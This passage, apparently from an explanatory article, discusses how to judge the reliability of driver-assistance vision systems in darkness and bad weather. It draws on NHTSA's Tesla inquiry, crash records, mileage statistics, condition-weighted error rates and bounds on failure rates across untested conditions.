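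But they are not evidence about ordinary darkness. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, limits the inquiry to conditions that the car cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. A footnote explains that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. A crash on a dark but otherwise clear road would therefore probably not count, although a night crash caused by dazzling lights could.

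The inquiry was still open in the autumn. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, lists no later step in the inquiry or resulting recall.

The crash in Fairfield, California, shows how hard it is to assign a cause. Just before midnight, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. Even if they do, the cause could be the darkness, the flares, the unusual road layout or a combination, and an alert driver might still have prevented the crash.

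Drivers normally keep many of a system's mistakes out of the crash record by correcting them. But their supervision may get worse at night. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the cabin camera that checks the driver's attention does not work in poor lighting. Suppose the vision system fails in 1% of encounters and the driver is inattentive 1% of the time. The two coincide once in 10,000 encounters if they are independent, but more often if darkness makes both more likely. In that case, a carmaker that multiplied the two averages would underestimate the danger.

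### Track tests, fleet records and benchmark scores

A track test of pedestrian braking avoids the problem of exposure. Testers send the same dummy across the same road in front of the same car, first in daylight and then in darkness, so a difference in stopping is due to the light. The test also covers the brakes and headlights, which an image benchmark leaves out. But it covers only a few set scenarios, and a carmaker that knows them in advance can fit its system to them, much as researchers can fit a method to a public split.

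Fleet records cover more roads, but they can show the effect of darkness only if both crashes and miles are broken down by light. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, which would still not give the miles driven in fog or at night. Company records can also miss the worst crashes, because, as Senator Markey's office points out, Tesla's automated reporting receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication equipment. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the question of how much the public can learn from federal records after redaction.

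Even complete fleet records would take a long time to cover rare conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a rate of one death per 108 million miles for human drivers in California. A system's cars would have to drive about 324 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the system does at least as well. If 2% of driving happens on wet nights, the cars would have to drive about 16 billion miles in total to show that they match the same rate on wet nights alone. The automated vehicles in Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement drove less than 17 million miles from 2017 to 2022.

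None of these crash records includes a vision benchmark score for the cars involved, so they can't show whether a better score means fewer crashes. To find out, researchers would need night scores for many versions of a system, and each version's crashes per mile after dark on similar roads. NHTSA has asked for some of the relevant information, including the software version in each crash and any comparisons of performance between versions, but nine crashes are far too few to compare versions. Without such a study, a carmaker has to infer reliability on the road from the benchmark score.

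### Weighting accuracy by the conditions of use

A benchmark's mix of conditions is rarely the mix in which people drive. If w_c is the share of use in condition c and a_c is the accuracy there, then

accuracy in use = Σ w_c a_c

The table gives a made-up example for a system that has to recognise pedestrians.

| Condition | Encounters | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 7,000 | 0.2% | 14 |
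| Wet day | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Dry night | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Wet night | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.68% | 68 |

The system is right in 99.32% of encounters, but 59% of its errors happen on wet nights, which make up 2% of encounters. Halving the error rate on wet nights would prevent 20 errors, compared with 7 for the same improvement on dry days.

A benchmark without wet nights, such as ACDC, could not show this. Even with correct weights for the other three conditions, it would give an error rate of 0.29%, less than half the true rate. A plain average over a benchmark with equal numbers of images from all four conditions would give 5.3%, nearly eight times the true rate.

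A random sample of driving includes each condition in roughly its true proportion, but it contains too few encounters in the rare condition. Among 1,000 random encounters, about 20 would be on wet nights, with perhaps four errors, and chance could easily make that one or eight. A better approach is to collect 1,000 wet-night encounters on purpose, estimate their error rate to within a few points, and then give that rate a 2% weight in the overall error rate. Benchmarks that overrepresent bad weather are useful for this, as long as they give separate results for each condition.

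The weights describe a place and its drivers, so they can change while the model stays the same. If the carmaker sells the car in a town where wet nights make up 6% of encounters and dry days make up correspondingly less, the errors rise from 68 to about 147. The carmaker needs to know the share of wet nights, which can't be calculated from the shares of night driving and rain alone. It should also weight errors by harm, since missing a pedestrian at 100 km/h matters more than missing one at walking pace.

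### Counting conditions instead of images

The weighted average covers only the listed conditions. Drivers will meet others, such as wet snow under orange lamps or low sun through a dirty windscreen, and the carmaker wants to know how often the system will fail in conditions that have not been tested.

A thousand images from one rainy night share the same streets, lamps and camera, so they are good evidence about that night but little evidence about the next one. Suppose accuracy averages 80% and varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a benchmark has 1,000 images from each of 10 conditions. Treating these as 10,000 independent images gives a standard error of 0.4 points. The correct figure is about 3.2 points. Almost all of it comes from variation between the 10 conditions (10/√10), so even a million images from each would hardly reduce it.

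Suppose a tester draws 10 conditions at random from all those in which people will use the system, sets a pass mark, and finds that the system passes in every one. If the system would fail in a fraction p of all conditions, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.26. At 95% confidence, the system could therefore still fail in up to about 26% of conditions. With one failure among the 10, the limit rises to about 39%.

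| Conditions tried, all passed | Failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that each pass is certain and that the conditions are independent. Certainty requires enough images per condition. Ten streets in Zurich on one evening are closer to one condition than to ten, because they share the same light and weather. The limit applies to the share of driving if the tester draws conditions in proportion to how much people drive in them. If every condition is equally likely to be drawn, the limit applies to the share of conditions on the list, so a rare hailstorm counts as much as an ordinary dusk.

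Most benchmark developers did not choose conditions at random. Koh and colleagues left out shifts that caused no drop, and Sakaridis and colleagues kept the stretches with intense weather. The 26% limit doesn't apply to such collections, and the true rate could be higher or lower. The wildlife cameras in WILDS are closer to a random sample, because the 48 test cameras were chosen at random from hundreds. A model that passed at all 48 could still fail at up to 6% of similar cameras.

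When a single factor changes gradually, a carmaker can reduce the number of tests considerably, because a system that works in bright street light and in weak street light will probably work in between. This reasoning is much less convincing for combinations of conditions. In the example above, the system made 0.5% errors on wet days and 0.5% on dry nights, but 20% on wet nights, which the carmaker could not have predicted from the other two figures.

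### Stating where a system may drive

A carmaker can reduce the problem by narrowing its claim. If it states that the system is for dry roads only, the 200 wet-night and 800 wet-day encounters no longer count, and the error rate falls from 0.68% to 0.27%. A narrow claim is also easier to test. A company that operates only on lit streets in one city can list those streets and drive a random sample of them in different months, whereas nobody can list every kind of night.

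The limit works only if the car stays within it, so the car has to detect rain that starts in the middle of a journey. Suppose that it misses the rain in a quarter of the wet-night encounters and keeps driving. At the usual error rate, those 50 encounters would still produce 10 of the 40 errors. They could well produce more, because whatever hides the rain from the cameras may hide pedestrians too. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

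The system also has to notice such conditions early enough. The same letter includes a request for the time from when an obscured stretch first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from recognition to an alert and to disengagement. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second. If recognition takes two seconds and the driver needs three more to take over, the car has travelled nearly 140 metres in conditions for which nobody claimed it was safe. A car without an attentive driver needs another fallback, such as slowing down and stopping, and the carmaker has to test that in the rain as well.

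The counting argument still applies within the stated conditions. "Dry night" includes lit high streets, unlit lanes, roadworks and oncoming headlights, and a system that has passed in 10 such situations chosen at random has the same 26% limit as before.
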